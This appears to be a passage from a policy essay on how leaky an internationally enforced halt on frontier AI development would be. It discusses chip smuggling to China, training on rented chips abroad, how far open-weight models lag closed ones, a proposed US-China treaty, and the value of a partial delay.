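Scher and colleagues argue that for a halt, the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters more than the ratio. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers moved more than 600,000 chips, compared with 100,000 in the example above. Many of these are in scattered lots, judging by one dealer who told reporters that companies bought 200 or 300 chips at a time. Just 3 per cent of the world's supply is enough for several leading projects, even though a sanction that let through only that much would look almost completely effective.

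The smuggling figures probably overstate how many chips would leak under a halt that China supported. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise them online. They could hardly do that if Beijing were enforcing the ban too.

Finding chips already in circulation would be hard even then. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data in which researchers traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Most of the others belong to smaller firms and unknown buyers, and between hundreds of thousands and several million have no known owner.

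### Training abroad on rented chips

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly by remotely using Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. TechSpot, citing a Financial Times report, says companies steadily moved training offshore after Washington tightened controls in April 2025 on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The companies leased the chips from non-Chinese operators in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia.

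Unlike smuggling, remote access to chips was generally lawful, provided that neither the chips' owner nor its parent company had its headquarters in China. The Commerce Department could have restricted it through chip export licences but had not done so. Remote access was therefore an exemption, like Europe's payments for Russian gas, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its smuggling estimate. Grunewald reckons that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's computing power.

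The legal difference between the two can be very small. Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba, which reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as security. When reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and heard that most of the directors were based in China. If the company was really Chinese, the servers it rented out had been exported illegally, even if they never left Malaysia.

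The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed the rules on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

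Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant", which works out at about 760 H100s. A Chinese developer that rented slightly fewer could pass the treaty's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about a month without anyone needing a licence. The rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from training leading models, not to enforce a treaty that doesn't exist, and controls for a halt would have to be much tighter.

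If the aim is to stop a project, rented chips are a less worrying leak than smuggled ones. Both train a model equally well, but a rented chip has an owner who signed a contract and a known address in a country that wants more American chips. The host government can order the owner to cut the customer off. Officials have no such way to cut off a server that has disappeared into China. Barnett recommends that governments steer small buyers towards renting, because it keeps chips in a few large data centres that officials can find.

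### Models that other developers already have

Even if allies stopped one American project completely, with no stray copies and no leaked chips, its American rivals might match its work within months. A government that feared the capability itself would have to stop all of them, and developers abroad would still remain.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to reach scores that closed models had achieved earlier. By this measure, the best open model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the best closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

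Other estimates of the lag are somewhat longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models as a whole are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

If China didn't join, stopping American developers would keep a capability from the rest of the world for perhaps three to seven months. The EU took 11 months to give itself the power to ban exports to a country that was re-exporting to Russia. At that pace, allies could still be drafting their second round of measures when a substitute appeared.

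The lag might grow if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers would have no leader to learn from and still rely on American chips. Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, according to financing filings that Grunewald cites and Moonshot disputes. If the filings are right, stopping the diversion of chips would also slow Chinese developers in building substitutes for American models. By contrast, a Chinese factory could make a replacement pump for Russia without any smuggled parts. The estimates also compare publicly available models, so a halt that caught a model before its release might delay a Chinese equivalent for longer than the estimated lag.

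### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that addresses this problem. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want the United States and China to lead the coalition together, through an executive council that includes both from the start.

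In 2022 the coalition had to work around the largest alternative supplier. Under an AI treaty, that supplier would be a founding member, and sanctions would be needed only against states that stayed out. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join for the security the treaty offers and for access to the AI it permits. If sanctions failed to stop a holdout, members could take other action to disrupt its project.

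New chips should be easier to control than most of the goods Russia bought, because their production depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of an essential type of machine. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that tracking every new chip from the factory would be enough to keep them from unauthorized users, and that governments could halt production as a last resort.

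Existing chips are the weak point. Scher and colleagues considered an agreement that scrapped them and the factories that make them, after which a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to leave the chips running under inspection so that people could keep using today's AI, but this means a country that cheated could get started much faster.

How much leakage such a treaty could survive depends on how quickly its members would notice and respond. Finke tries to quantify this for an agreement between the NATO countries and China. He imagines a state outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a site for them. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so he recommends that members be able to withdraw at four months' notice, in time to stay ahead.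 The coalition froze Russia's reserves much faster than that, but nearly every attempt it made to close a leak took longer than four months.

Members would also have to trust one another, whereas the 2022 coalition hardly had to rely on such trust. Each side would suspect the other of hiding chips in military data centres. Barnett finds some precedent in the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their proposed treaty does not exist, and suggest building up to the treaty in stages.

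### What a delay is worth

A leaky halt may still be worthwhile, because some dangers shrink if people have time to prepare. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency and large technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption, which advances in AI had put at risk. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports that McGuire wants stricter chip controls partly to give organisations time for those upgrades. If a model that can break old encryption reaches criminals three months later, more banks and hospitals will have replaced theirs by then. Each extra month protects a few more of them, so this kind of halt, like sanctions, can help even if it only partly succeeds.

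That reply is weaker for dangers that nobody knows how to prepare for. Scher and colleagues worry mainly about AI that is much more capable than people and does not share human aims. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, since researchers may need much longer to learn how to build such systems safely. Finke also warns that developers who expect a halt to end on a fixed date can spend it preparing to scale up as soon as it ends.

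A leaky halt could also delay the wrong people. Companies with share listings and government contracts would probably obey, as Anthropic did in June, while a project that continued on smuggled chips would be willing to break the law and have every reason to avoid safety inspectors. In the 10 per cent case above, that project would take about 22 months to catch up with the developers who had stopped. A government that could not find it by then might do better to lift the halt early and let the law-abiding companies resume under supervision.
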